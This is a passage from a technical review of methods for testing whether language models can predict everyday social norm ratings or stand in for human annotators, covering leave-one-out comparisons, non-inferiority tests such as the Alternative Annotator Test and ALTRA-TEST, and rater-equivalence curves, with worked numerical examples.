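| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | 1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Run at a football game | 4.55 | 3.22 | 1.14 | 3.30 | 1.97 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 2.84 | 2.96 | 2.18 | 1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
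| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |

If people's ratings of reading in church scatter by 2 points, as in the constructed example, more than nine out of ten people were closer to the average on this item than GPT-4.5 was, even though the model beat all 555 people over their whole sets of items. A robot designer should therefore look at the model's largest misses as well as the share of people it beat, particularly for behaviors the robot will often have to judge.

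Strimling and colleagues offer a separate explanation for several of these errors. Films and books may make kissing at the movies seem more acceptable than other moviegoers find it. Mumbling is the most considerate way to talk in a movie theater, though the word suggests bad manners. The error about reading in church may come from the ambiguity of "read" described earlier.

The models also tend to err in the same direction. The correlation between two models' errors ranges from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of this correlation is an artifact, because all four models are scored against the same panel means, so their errors share those panels' chance deviations. With 40 raters, two constructed models whose own errors were independent would still show a correlation of about 0.09. The measured correlations are much higher, so the models share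 real weaknesses, and asking a second model is a poor check on the first.

### Why "beats every human" is a modest claim

One person's answer includes their full deviation from the average. A model that predicts the average doesn't have this source of error, so it can be quite inaccurate and still come closer to the average than almost everyone.

In the constructed example, a model could beat nearly everyone even if its average error were only a quarter smaller than a typical person's. If the model's errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, its mean absolute error would be 1.20, compared with 1.60 for a typical person, and it would beat about 99 percent of people who each rated 50 items. Scoring the model on each person's own 50 items would lower that share to about 97 percent because of chance variation in the model's errors.

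The share also depends on how many items each person rates. Everyone in the constructed example is an equally good judge of norms, so people's scores differ only by chance. Chance affects the scores less as each person rates more items.

| Standard deviation of the model's errors | 10 items per person | 50 items per person | 200 items per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
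| 1.5 | 85% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1.8 | 65% | 83% | 97% |

A model with errors of 1.8, barely more accurate than a person, beats 65 percent of people in a short survey and 97 percent in a long one. The share of people beaten is therefore a measure of how certain it is that the model is better than a typical person, and a much weaker measure of how much better it is. A paper should report the average errors of the model and of people alongside the share.

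How well one person agrees with the rest therefore doesn't limit how well a model can predict average ratings. GPT-4.5 was still short of the actual limit. Because the panels' median standard error was 0.32, even a perfect predictor would miss the average ratings by about 0.26 points, and GPT-4.5 missed them by 0.68.

A model can outperform most individuals but still do worse than their combined judgment, as a study from personality research shows. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, people and models predicted how strongly answers to different questionnaire items correlate. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did better than the vast majority of academic experts. But the median of the experts' predictions was more accurate than either model's predictions, because the experts' large individual errors partly canceled out.

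A model can also beat nearly everyone in a society even if its answers don't reflect what is distinctive about that society. The constructed example could include a second community whose true means differ from the first community's by a standard deviation of 1. A model that repeated its answers for the first community would have errors of about 1.4 in the second and would still beat about 99 percent of the people there.

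Real models have this weakness. Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate average ratings in 90 societies. On average, the differences between societies were less than half as large in the models' estimates as in the survey. The models' estimates of which societies were more accepting of a given behavior correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33, although the highest correlation possible given chance variation in the survey was about 0.90. A leave-one-out comparison within each society could easily fail to detect these errors, because differences between individuals can be much larger than differences between societies.

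In a quite different view of the American result, an early blog post, *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), describes the game as "rigged in favor of humans" because people's typical answers define what is correct. People do have some advantages, since their own ratings are probably included in the target average and they are likely to interpret ambiguous items as the other raters do. But most people's own opinions differ from that average. People also gave one answer where the models gave five, and nobody asked them to predict the average. The post is right, however, that predicting a norm correctly does not show that a model will follow it.

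Models don't always outscore almost everyone, however. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median, and the best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5 percent of people. Each model was scored on the same 50 statements as the person it was compared with. The study differs from that of Strimling and colleagues in its subject, its models and its use of yes-or-no answers, so we can't attribute the contrast in results to a single cause. Nguyen and colleagues also asked people and models the same questions, a difference that deserves closer attention.

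### Own view or estimate of others

The models in the American study estimated an average, while the people gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge appropriateness are mainly reporting a shared norm as they perceive it, and only to a small extent expressing a personal preference. Someone who says singing on a bus is inappropriate, for instance, is describing a rule they think others hold too. On this view, a rating's distance from the average measures how accurately the person perceives the norm.

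The argument has some force, because the question draws on more than taste. People can enjoy singing on buses and still call it inappropriate. Strimling and colleagues also cite psychological research on how people infer others' attitudes, including work on pluralistic ignorance. But pluralistic ignorance occurs when people misjudge what others think, often because many privately reject a norm that they believe everyone else accepts. In such situations, a person's own view differs from their estimate of other people's views.

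Nguyen and colleagues' data allow a partial test, because every participant said both whether they agreed with a statement and whether most other people would. Of the 22 people who judged "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed and 21 thought most others would agree, so at least two of the three who disagreed knew they were in the minority. For a statement that accountants are good at mathematics and logic, 89 percent agreed and everyone expected others to agree. Scoring these people by their own views would count some of them as wrong about the majority view, even though they had identified it correctly.

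These are only two examples from 4,407 statements, and "Do you agree?" is a more personal question than "How appropriate is this?" But they show that a dissenting answer can be the opinion of someone who knows the prevailing view. The defense by Strimling and colleagues holds only if such cases are rare among appropriateness ratings, and their data cannot show whether they are.

How much this matters depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose that half the variance in people's deviations in the constructed example comes from personal opinion, and that people could set that opinion aside when asked to estimate the average. The standard deviation of their errors would then fall from 2 to 1.41.

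| Standard deviation of the model's errors | People beaten when they give their own view | People beaten when they estimate the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | over 99.9% | over 99% |
| 1.5 | 99% | 28% |

The constructed model would hardly be affected, but the less accurate one would drop from beating nearly everyone to losing to most people. The result for GPT-4.5 would probably hold too, since its error is even smaller than the constructed model's. In practice, people may find it hard to set their own opinions aside, which would make the drop smaller.

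Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch as a limitation and suggest giving people the estimating task. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) reports a study that gave people this task on the same 555 items, and the models still clearly outperformed the average person.

Another way to remove the mismatch is to change the question the model answers. For 30 scenarios, Eriksson and colleagues asked their four models directly how appropriate a behavior was in a given society, without mentioning any respondents. Three models became slightly better at telling societies apart, and the fourth stayed about the same. The phrase "estimate the average" therefore does not seem to be what makes models accurate, at least for differences between societies. But the direct question still named a society, so it did not ask for the model's own view.

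Nguyen and colleagues asked models both for their own view and for what most people would think, and most models nearly always gave the same answer to both questions. When the answers differed, the statement was usually an aphorism. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed that 80 percent of success is showing up, but correctly predicted that most people would agree. The choice of question may therefore matter more for people, who have personal opinions that they can distinguish from the norm.

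### Paying people to match each other

In 2013, the economists Krupka and Weber published a method of asking about norms that discourages people from giving their own opinion. Participants rate how socially appropriate an action is and earn money if their answer matches the one other participants gave most often, so someone who disagrees with the prevailing view does best by reporting it anyway.

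In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) used the method to study an economic game in which one player decides how to split £10 with another, who must accept the split. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated eleven possible splits, from giving nothing to giving everything, on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. Half judged splits chosen by a person, and the rest judged splits chosen by a language model on a person's behalf. Participants received £0.75 for taking part and another £0.50 if they picked the most common answer for one randomly selected split.

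A bonus for matching the majority changes what the answers mean. If everyone knows which side the majority is on for the 60 percent item in the constructed example, all 40 raters will answer yes to earn the bonus. A model that always says "acceptable" then agrees with 100 percent of the answers, compared with 60 percent when people give their own views. The 40 percent who object still do, but the data no longer record their objections. Such answers are good evidence of what people believe the norm is, but a poor guide to how many people a robot would annoy.

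The bonus also rewards people for finding the most common answer, which may be far from the average. Suppose that 40 percent of people privately consider an action very inappropriate, 35 percent somewhat appropriate and 25 percent very appropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou code the four answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, so the average opinion would be −0.03, almost exactly in the middle of the scale. A participant who knew this distribution should still answer "very inappropriate". If the researchers had asked a model to estimate the average and compared its estimate with the participants' answers, they would have counted a correct estimate as a large error.

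The experiment shows that the two summaries can lead to different conclusions. On average, people rated splits made by a language model as less appropriate than the same splits made by a person, but the most common response was the same for both. A researcher who defines the norm as the most common response would conclude that the same norm applies to people and machines, while one who uses averages would find a stricter standard for machines.

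Paying participants for matches can also sustain a false belief that everyone shares, because each participant tries to predict the answers of others who are doing the same. If most people privately accept robots that enter without knocking but think that others object, paid participants will answer that entering is inappropriate. A model whose answers matched people's private opinions would score badly against theirs.

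| What researchers ask people | What a careful answer reports | What to score it against |
|---|---|---|
| How appropriate do you find this? | The person's own view | Other people's own views |
| How will people rate this on average? | An estimate of the average view | The average of people's own views |
| Which answer will most participants give? (paid) | A guess at the most common answer | The most common answer in the same task |

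A leave-one-out comparison is easiest to interpret when the held-out person and the model answer the same question from the table. The table's second question is whether a model knows a community's average opinion better than its members do. Answering it requires two groups of people. One group gives its own views, which supply the average, and the other estimates that average, as the model does. The estimators' own views are not part of the average, so no one needs to be held out.

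## Testing whether a model can stand in for a rater

A researcher who has ratings for 555 behaviors and wants ratings for another thousand can recruit more people or use a model. Knowing the share of people a model beats isn't enough to choose between them without a rule for how good the model must be. That rule needs two numbers, which the researcher should fix before looking at the results.

The test requires the researcher to choose two numbers. The first is the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss in answer quality that the researcher will accept when replacing a person with a model. A model costs much less than a person, so it can be worth using even if its answers are slightly worse. The second is the error rate, usually 5 percent, which limits how often the test may approve a model whose real loss exceeds the margin.

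An ordinary significance test is unsuitable here because it assumes that the model and people are equally good, and a study with few items will rarely refute that even if the model is worse. A non-inferiority test assumes that the model's loss exceeds the margin, and the model passes only if the data make this implausible. Having few items therefore makes it harder for the model to pass.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

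Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out comparison into a test of this kind.

1. Hold out one rater.
2. For each item the rater answered, measure how close the rater and the model each come to the other raters' answers. For choices, closeness is the share of the others who gave the same answer. For ratings, it is the root of the average squared distance from their answers.
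3. Count the items on which the model was closer and those on which the rater was closer.
4. Test whether the rater's lead is smaller than a cost allowance, $\varepsilon$.
5. Repeat for every rater and correct for the number of tests.
6. Pass the model if it wins against at least half of the raters.

If the model is closer on $a_j$ of $n$ items and rater $j$ on $b_j$, the rater's lead and the test statistic are

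$$\bar d_j = \frac{b_j-a_j}{n}, \qquad t_j = \frac{\bar d_j-\varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the item results, scored 1 when the rater is closer, −1 when the model is closer and 0 for a tie. A strongly negative $t_j$ is evidence that the rater's real lead is below the allowance.

The correction in step 5 is necessary because a model compared with many raters will beat some of them by luck. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of false wins among declared wins to at most 5 percent. The tests depend on one another because each rater also helps to judge the others, and the procedure remains valid under that dependence.

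For numeric ratings, if the model has a smaller squared distance from the other raters' answers than the human rater does, it is also closer to their mean, and vice versa. The test therefore picks the same winner on each item as a leave-one-out comparison would, but it ignores how large the errors are. GPT-4.5's error of 3.7 points on reading in church would count as just one lost item.

### A case with three raters

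Suppose three people and a model answer 100 yes-or-no questions about acceptable behavior, and one person is held out to see whether that person or the model better matches the other two. The held-out rater matches better on questions where all three people agree and the model gives the opposite answer, while the model matches better where the held-out rater disagrees with the other two and the model agrees with them. The rater and the model tie on all remaining questions.

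All three raters agree on 67 items, and the model's answer differs from theirs on 10 of these. Rater A is the lone dissenter on 18 items, and the model matches the other two raters on 14 of them. It matches the majority on 8 of the 11 items where B is the lone dissenter, and on 3 of the 4 where C is.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model closer | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| Rater closer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
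| Tie | 76 | 82 | 87 |
| Rater's lead, in percentage points | −4 | 2 | 7 |
| p-value with an allowance of 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.20 |
| p-value with an allowance of 0.15 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.013 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this good for the model if the rater's real lead equaled the allowance. With an allowance of 0.10, two of the three p-values are below 0.05, so the model would win two comparisons without a correction. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure sets stricter limits for three tests: 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. Under these limits, the model wins only against rater A, so it fails.

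With an allowance of 0.15, the same model beats all three raters. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.10 when the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.20 when they are experts, because replacing an expert saves more money. So this model fails if the researcher classes the three raters as crowd workers and passes if the researcher classes them as skilled. A reader can conclude very little from a pass without knowing the allowance, because in tests of four models on ten real data sets, the models failed almost everywhere when it was below 0.05 and passed almost everywhere when it was above 0.30.

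Calderon and colleagues also report the average advantage probability, which they use to compare models. It is the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the held-out rater, averaged over raters. Here it is 0.90, even though the model failed the test, because most items are ties and ties count in the model's favor. Scored the same way, with ties in their favor, raters A, B and C would get 0.86, 0.92 and 0.97.

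### An advantage for the commonest answer

Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model in their test gives the mean of all the raters' answers, or the majority answer when raters choose among options. Such a model never gives a minority answer. The test therefore belongs with the standards based on averages, even though it compares the model with individual raters.

A model can pass without distinguishing between the items. Suppose 60 percent of people accept each of 100 behaviors, and the model answers "acceptable" every time. Compared with each of three raters, the model will lose on the about six behaviors that all three reject and win on the about 14 that only that rater rejects. With an allowance of 0.10, it would usually pass.

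Something close to this happened when experts rated whether computer-written summaries were consistent with their source. The experts gave the top score 89 percent of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2024, passed the test on this question, although its ratings for the whole data set correlated with people's at only 0.12. Of the six models, only Mistral-7B gave the top score about as often as the experts did. Calderon and colleagues regard this match as a real form of agreement that correlations miss, but also offer a version of the test that gives rare answers more weight. Anyone testing a model on norms that most people accept should use that version or also report a correlation.

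### When different people rate different items

The Alternative Annotator Test requires researchers to know which rater gave each answer, and each rater should have answered at least 30 items. The American norm survey would qualify, since each participant rated 50 items. Many data sets wouldn't, because their raters answered only a few items each or their publishers removed the rater identifiers.

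*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't use raters' identities. It checks whether people's answers still agree as well after a model's answer replaces one of them.

1. Draw items at random, as many as the data set contains, allowing the same item to come up more than once.
2. For each drawn item, pick three of its human answers at random.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these panels of three, $R_h$.
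4. Replace one random answer in each panel with the model's and calculate alpha again, $R_m$.
5. Add the margin to the change in alpha, giving $R_m - R_h + \varepsilon$.
6. Repeat a few hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95 percent of the repetitions.

The margin depends on how much people disagree:

$$\varepsilon = c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1-R_h)$$

By default $c$ is 0.1, a value the researchers chose for a panel size of $k_c = 3$. The fraction shrinks the margin as the panel size $k$ grows, because a single answer has less influence in a larger panel. With panels of three, the margin is 10 percent of the human disagreement $1-R_h$, so if people's alpha is 0.50, the model is allowed to lower it to 0.45.

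This allows the model to be further from people than 10 percent suggests. Three answers form three pairs, and the model's answer is in two of them. If the model disagrees with people 15 percent more than they disagree with one another, the panel's average disagreement rises by two thirds of that, or 10 percent. (The calculation assumes that the model gives each answer about as often overall as people do.)

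In the constructed example, where people's alpha is 0.50, different replacements have these effects.

| Source of the third answer | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Another person | 0.50 |
| A perfect predictor of the true means | 0.60 |
| The constructed model, with errors of 1 | 0.57 |
| A model with errors of 2.5 | 0.46 |
| The constructed model with 2 points added to every answer | 0.45 |
| *Lowest value within the margin* | 0.45 |

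The constructed model raises agreement because it is closer to the true means than a person is. But with enough items, a model with errors of 2.5 could also pass, even though its mean absolute error would be 2.0, compared with 1.6 for a typical person. Adding 2 points to every answer puts the constructed model at the limit for passing, because alpha, unlike a correlation, counts that shift as disagreement.

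### Which models passed

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could process every format, which left 201 pairs of model and data set. With the default prompt, which told them to reason before answering, the models passed in 71 pairs, or 35 percent. When the researchers counted each model's best result from up to five prompting methods, the number rose to 95, or 47 percent.

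The second figure is probably somewhat too high. The 5 percent error rate is guaranteed only when the prompt is chosen without looking at the test data. Someone who tries five prompts on the same items and keeps the best gives an unsuitable model up to five chances to pass. It is safer to choose the prompt on one set of items and run the test on another.

Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. All the models passed at inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews, and none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was or how hateful a comment was. The data set closest to social norms was Scruples, a collection of Reddit stories with commenters' judgments of who was in the wrong. People's alpha on Scruples was 0.38, so the margin was about 0.06 and a panel that included a model needed an alpha of at least 0.32.

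| Panel on Scruples, default prompt | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 |
| Two people and Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.44 |
| Two people and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.43 |
| Two people and GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.39 |
| *Three people* | 0.38 |
| Two people and GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.35 |
| *Lowest value within the margin* | 0.32 |
| Two people and Gemma-3-12B | 0.27 |
| Two people and Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 |
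| Two people and Qwen3-8B | 0.18 |
| Two people and Gemma-3-4B | 0.14 |
| Two people and Qwen3-14B | 0.10 |
| Two people and Llama-3.2-3B | 0.08 |

All six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fail because they are outside the margin. They have at most 14 billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence about larger open models. The five commercial models are within the margin, but to pass they must also stay within it in 95 percent of the repetitions. The three Gemini models are well inside the margin, and GPT-5.6 Luna is the closest to its edge. Across all the data sets, four results failed the 95 percent requirement even though average agreement had not fallen.

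Simulations suggest that the test usually gives the right result when items have correct answers. With 200 items, models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed 98 percent of the time, and less accurate ones about 1 percent. Omar and colleagues found that their test passed more of the good models than the Alternative Annotator Test did when both wrongly passed models at the same rate. Calderon, Reichart and Dror worked on both tests, so the comparison doesn't come from a competing group. On a set of photographs with known labels, the test's result matched a direct comparison of accuracy in 44 of 45 cases.

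Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with people. If most raters and the model misread an item in the same way, their agreement counts in the model's favor. Answers from participants who let a chatbot fill in the survey also count in its favor.

### When people barely agree

The margin grows with human disagreement, so a model that answers at random can pass if people's answers share almost no signal, a case Omar and colleagues simulated.

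| People's alpha | How often a random model passed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.20 | never |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 6 to 12 percent |
| below 0.05 | 62 to 92 percent |

The pattern arises because replacing one of three people with a random model leaves only one of the three pairs with two people, so alpha falls to a third of its former value. This loss, two thirds of $R_h$, is smaller than the margin of $0.1(1-R_h)$ whenever $R_h$ is below 0.13. With 200 items, chance variation prevents a random model from passing when $R_h$ is just below 0.13, but in a much larger study the model would pass.

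Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when the human raters' alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 data sets have a lower alpha, and passing the test on those means little. In four of the five, people chose between two images, videos, voices or web pages. Norm researchers could also get a low alpha, even with careful raters. In a survey like the earlier example, where 60 percent of people accept each behavior, alpha is zero. A program that flips a weighted coin could then replace a rater without lowering the panel's agreement.

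### Majority and minority groups

A passing result also may not show whose judgments the model reproduces. Suppose a care home wants to test a model for its robot. Of the available raters, 70 percent are staff and 30 percent are residents. Each group is unanimous, but the two groups agree on only half of the yes-or-no questions.

| Panel | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Three people | 0.58 |
| Two people and a model that answers like the staff | 0.66 |
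| Two people and a model that answers like the residents | 0.39 |
| *Lowest value within the margin* | 0.54 |

The test passes the first model, which contradicts the residents on half of the questions, and fails the second, whose answers match the residents' views exactly. If the robot will work in residents' rooms, the second model is the better choice.

Omar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two groups of different sizes. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, and could do so even when it made somewhat more errors than people. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated, even if it was more accurate about that group's views than people were. The difference disappeared as the groups approached equal size.

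Their remedy is to run the test separately within each group, drawing all three human answers from that group's members. They tried this on 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, dividing the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

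These failures were narrow, and a model that must pass 13 tests could easily fail one by chance. Latinx raters also had the highest agreement of any group, with an alpha of 0.25, which made their margin slightly stricter. In eight of the 13 groups, alpha was below the recommended 0.2. The results justify collecting more ratings from the groups in question, but they don't establish that these models misjudge what Latinx people consider safe.

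The method requires group labels and at least three answers per item from each group. Researchers can't use it if they don't know which groups disagree, or if only one or two members of a minority answered each item.

### Models that agree too well

In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, the panel agreed more after the model joined it. Higher agreement helps if the researcher wants one reliable answer per item, but it is a drawback if the answers are supposed to show how opinions vary, because a model that always gives the prevailing view makes a community look more united than it is.

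Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version for this purpose, in which agreement may neither fall nor rise by more than the margin. They set $c$ to 0.125 for this version because almost no model that was better than people could pass with 0.1. In the constructed example, this makes the margin about 0.06, so the model fails because it raises alpha by 0.07, even though it is twice as accurate as a person.

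Failing this version is weak evidence against a model. Even simulated models with the same error rate as people passed only 36 percent of the time with 200 items and 52 percent with 300. Passing also doesn't prove that a model's answers vary realistically. Adding random noise to the constructed model's answers until its errors were as large as a person's would return alpha to 0.50, and the model could pass. Its answers would then vary as much as people's, but the variation wouldn't reflect what anyone thinks. A researcher who needs realistic variety should compare the model's response distribution with people's directly, which Omar and colleagues leave for future work.

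### The same verdict for different reasons

Both tests compare only the answers. *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, published in August 2026, also compares the reasons behind them. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each of 500 short moral scenarios and gave a reason. Seven models did the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88 to 89 percent of the scenarios.

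Two annotators agreed with each other on 88 percent of verdicts. This is close to the models' scores, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the models were scored against the majority verdict, not against a single annotator. If each pair among three people agrees on 88 percent of two-way choices, each person matches the majority of the three about 94 percent of the time, partly because that majority includes their own vote.

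The annotators' and models' reasons differed most clearly when the scenario contained an excuse. In one, a driver says they needn't pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. The annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all items with an excuse, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, in 38 percent of cases, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" in 57 percent.

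In one item, someone said they needn't walk the dog soon because they had walked him yesterday. All the annotators rejected the excuse as irrelevant. Several models rejected it as morally wrong, and one accepted it. On other items, a model that checks for wrongdoing instead of relevance may accept excuses that are innocent but irrelevant.

People also give different reasons from one another, so their own agreement is the right benchmark for the models.

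| What annotators and models had to explain | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Principles that make an action wrong (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Principles that apply to an excuse (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Main reason for the verdict on an excuse (agreement) | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Reason an expectation is fair or unfair (agreement) | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The models disagree with people 12 percent more than people disagree with one another in the first row, 4 percent more in the second, 26 percent more in the third and 29 percent more in the last. For a rough comparison, the default margin of the test by Omar and colleagues allows about 15 percent. By that standard, the models' choice of principles is within the range of an additional person's, but their main reasons about excuses and fairness are not. The figures pool all seven models, including four weaker open ones, so the leading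 models may do better. The annotators had a broadly Central European background, and people from other backgrounds might give other reasons.

The reason a model or a person gives for a verdict may not be what produced it. The stated reason still matters if a robot has to explain itself to someone who objects. A researcher who plans to use a model's explanations can collect reasons from a fixed list and run the replacement test on them as well as on the verdicts.

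## Finding how many people a model's answer is worth

A model that can replace one rater may still be less accurate than a small group. Someone who would otherwise pay several people to judge each item needs to know how many of them the model could replace. Resnick and colleagues call this number the rater equivalence. It is the size of the human panel whose combined answer scores as well as the model's.

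### Building the curve

1. For each item, set aside one rater's answer as the target.
2. Draw one of the remaining answers at random and score it against the target.
3. Draw two of the remaining answers, combine them, usually by taking their mean, and score the result. Do the same with three, four and more.
4. Repeat with other random choices of raters and average the scores for each panel size.
5. Plot the average score against the panel size. Resnick and colleagues call the result a power curve.
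6. Score the model against the same targets and find the panel size at which the curve reaches the model's score.

The curve usually reaches the model's score between two whole numbers. A rater equivalence of 1.96 means that the model does as well as two raters on 96 percent of the items and one rater on the rest. The number of answers per item limits how far the curve extends. If five people rated each item and one of them supplies the target, the curve ends at four, and a researcher can say only that a model that scores above that point is worth at least four people.

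In the constructed example, the mean of $k$ people estimates the true mean with an error variance of $4/k$. The model's error variance is 1, so its answer is worth four people.

| Predictor | Squared error against the true means | Absolute error against the true means | Absolute error against one set-aside rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 4 | 1.60 | 2.26 |
| Mean of two | 2 | 1.13 | 1.95 |
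| Mean of three | 1.33 | 0.92 | 1.84 |
| Mean of four | 1 | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| Mean of five | 0.8 | 0.71 | 1.75 |
| Mean of ten | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| *The constructed model* | 1 | 0.80 | 1.78 |

On a given item, the model's answer is closer to the true mean than one person's answer 70 percent of the time, but closer than the mean of five people's answers 46 percent of the time.

A model can beat nearly everyone individually and still have a low rater equivalence. The less accurate model, with errors of 1.5, beat about 99 percent of people who each rated 50 items, but it is worth fewer than two people.

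The last column shows that the curve flattens as panels grow. Adding a fifth person lowers the error against a set-aside rater by only 2 percent, so a small chance difference in a good model's score can change its rater equivalence considerably.

### Keeping the two groups apart

The rater who supplies the target must not also be on the panel the model is compared with, for the same reason that a leave-one-out comparison excludes a person's own answer from the average. In the constructed example, a perfect predictor of the true means has a squared error of 4 against any single rater, while the mean of five raters has a squared error of only 3.2 against any one of those five. The perfect predictor would therefore have a larger error than a panel of any size that included the target rater, and its rater equivalence would be below one.

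A less obvious form of the mistake is to draw small panels from the 40 raters and score them against the mean of all 40. The constructed model would then seem to be worth 3.3 people instead of four. The distortion is worse for better models. A model with errors of 0.5, which is worth 16 people, would seem to be worth about nine.

The model and the human panels also need to be scored against the same target. Resnick and colleagues warn against comparing a model's correlation with all raters' majority vote to one person's correlation with another, because the majority vote is a less noisy target than a single person's answer.

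### Combining people's answers well

A poor way of combining answers makes the human panel weaker and the model look stronger. Suppose 60 percent of people accept each behavior in a survey, and a program always answers "acceptable". The program agrees with a randomly chosen person 60 percent of the time. The majority vote of five people agrees with that person 54 percent of the time, and larger panels approach 60 percent without reaching it. Because no panel matches the program, this measure rates it as worth infinitely many people, even though its answer doesn't depend on the behavior.

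Resnick and colleagues offer a better method, the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner, which also uses the answers to other items. If the next answer was yes on 90 percent of the other items that had two yes answers and one no, it predicts a 90 percent chance of yes for an item with those three answers. In the survey above, it would predict a 60 percent chance of yes whatever the panel had said. Always answering yes would then give 60 percent agreement without asking anyone about the item, so the program would be worth zero people.

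The same problem occurs in real data. Researchers had shown people pairs of images from Reddit and asked which they preferred. Resnick and colleagues used cross-entropy to measure how well the images' net upvotes predicted the choice. The upvotes were worth 11.41 people when the panel's prediction was the share of its members who chose each image, but only 2.39 with the better method. After one person chooses the left image, the first method predicts that everyone will, and cross-entropy penalizes such overconfidence heavily.

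Even the mean of numeric ratings can be improved. When a small panel rates an item very high, the rating is probably partly due to chance, so a better estimate is somewhat closer to the average of all items. In the constructed example, the best such adjustment lowers the squared error of $k$ people from $4/k$ to $4/(k+1)$, so the model is worth three people instead of four. Adjusting the model's answers in the same way lowers its squared error from 1 to 0.8 and makes it worth four people again.

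Resnick and colleagues found that a program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 4.24 raters. After they adjusted its probabilities to match how often raters actually reported an attack, it was worth 7.63. The program's developers had found it better than three people and worse than five, but they used a different target, different measures and a different sample of comments. If a robot will use a model's answers without adjusting them, the relevant figure is the unadjusted one.

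### Groups of people on American norms

*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* applies the idea of a competing panel to the 555 everyday behaviors from the earlier American study. Six models and 320 people estimated the average American rating of each behavior, and the models clearly beat the average person. Averaging estimates across several models improved accuracy only a little, while averaging across people improved it greatly. Combining people's and models' estimates worked substantially better than using either alone.

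People often gave extreme answers, treating a behavior as simply right or wrong even though the task was to estimate an average. Such answers are individually poor, but their errors can cancel out when averaged. If the true average is 6 on a scale from 0 to 9, and two thirds of people answer 9 while one third answer 0, everyone misses by at least 3 points but the mean is exactly right.

The figures from Strimling and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how many people's ratings must be averaged to beat a model on these behaviors. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and the published averages have a standard error of 0.32, the mean rating of $k$ new people would miss the published averages by about $0.80\sqrt{4/k+0.1}$ points. This equals GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 at between six and seven people and Claude Sonnet 4's error of 0.87 at just under four. By this calculation,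 the mean of seven people would beat both models, although GPT-4.5 beat 99.6 percent of individuals and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0 percent, even with the models' estimates rounded to whole numbers.

The calculation applies to people who give their own views. A panel of people who estimate the average view could need to be larger or smaller. As a panel grows, the mean of its members' own views approaches the true average, which is defined by such views, but the mean of their estimates may not, because people can share a false belief about what others think.

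### Why averaging models helps so little

Suppose $N$ estimates have the same error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two of them correlate at $\rho_{\text{err}}$. The error variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho_{\text{err}} + \frac{1-\rho_{\text{err}}}{N}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks as $N$ grows. The first is the error that the estimates share, which averaging cannot remove. The table shows squared errors for the case where people's errors are independent, as in the constructed example, and the errors of models like the constructed one are correlated.

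| Number of estimates averaged | People | Models, errors correlated at 0.5 | Models, errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

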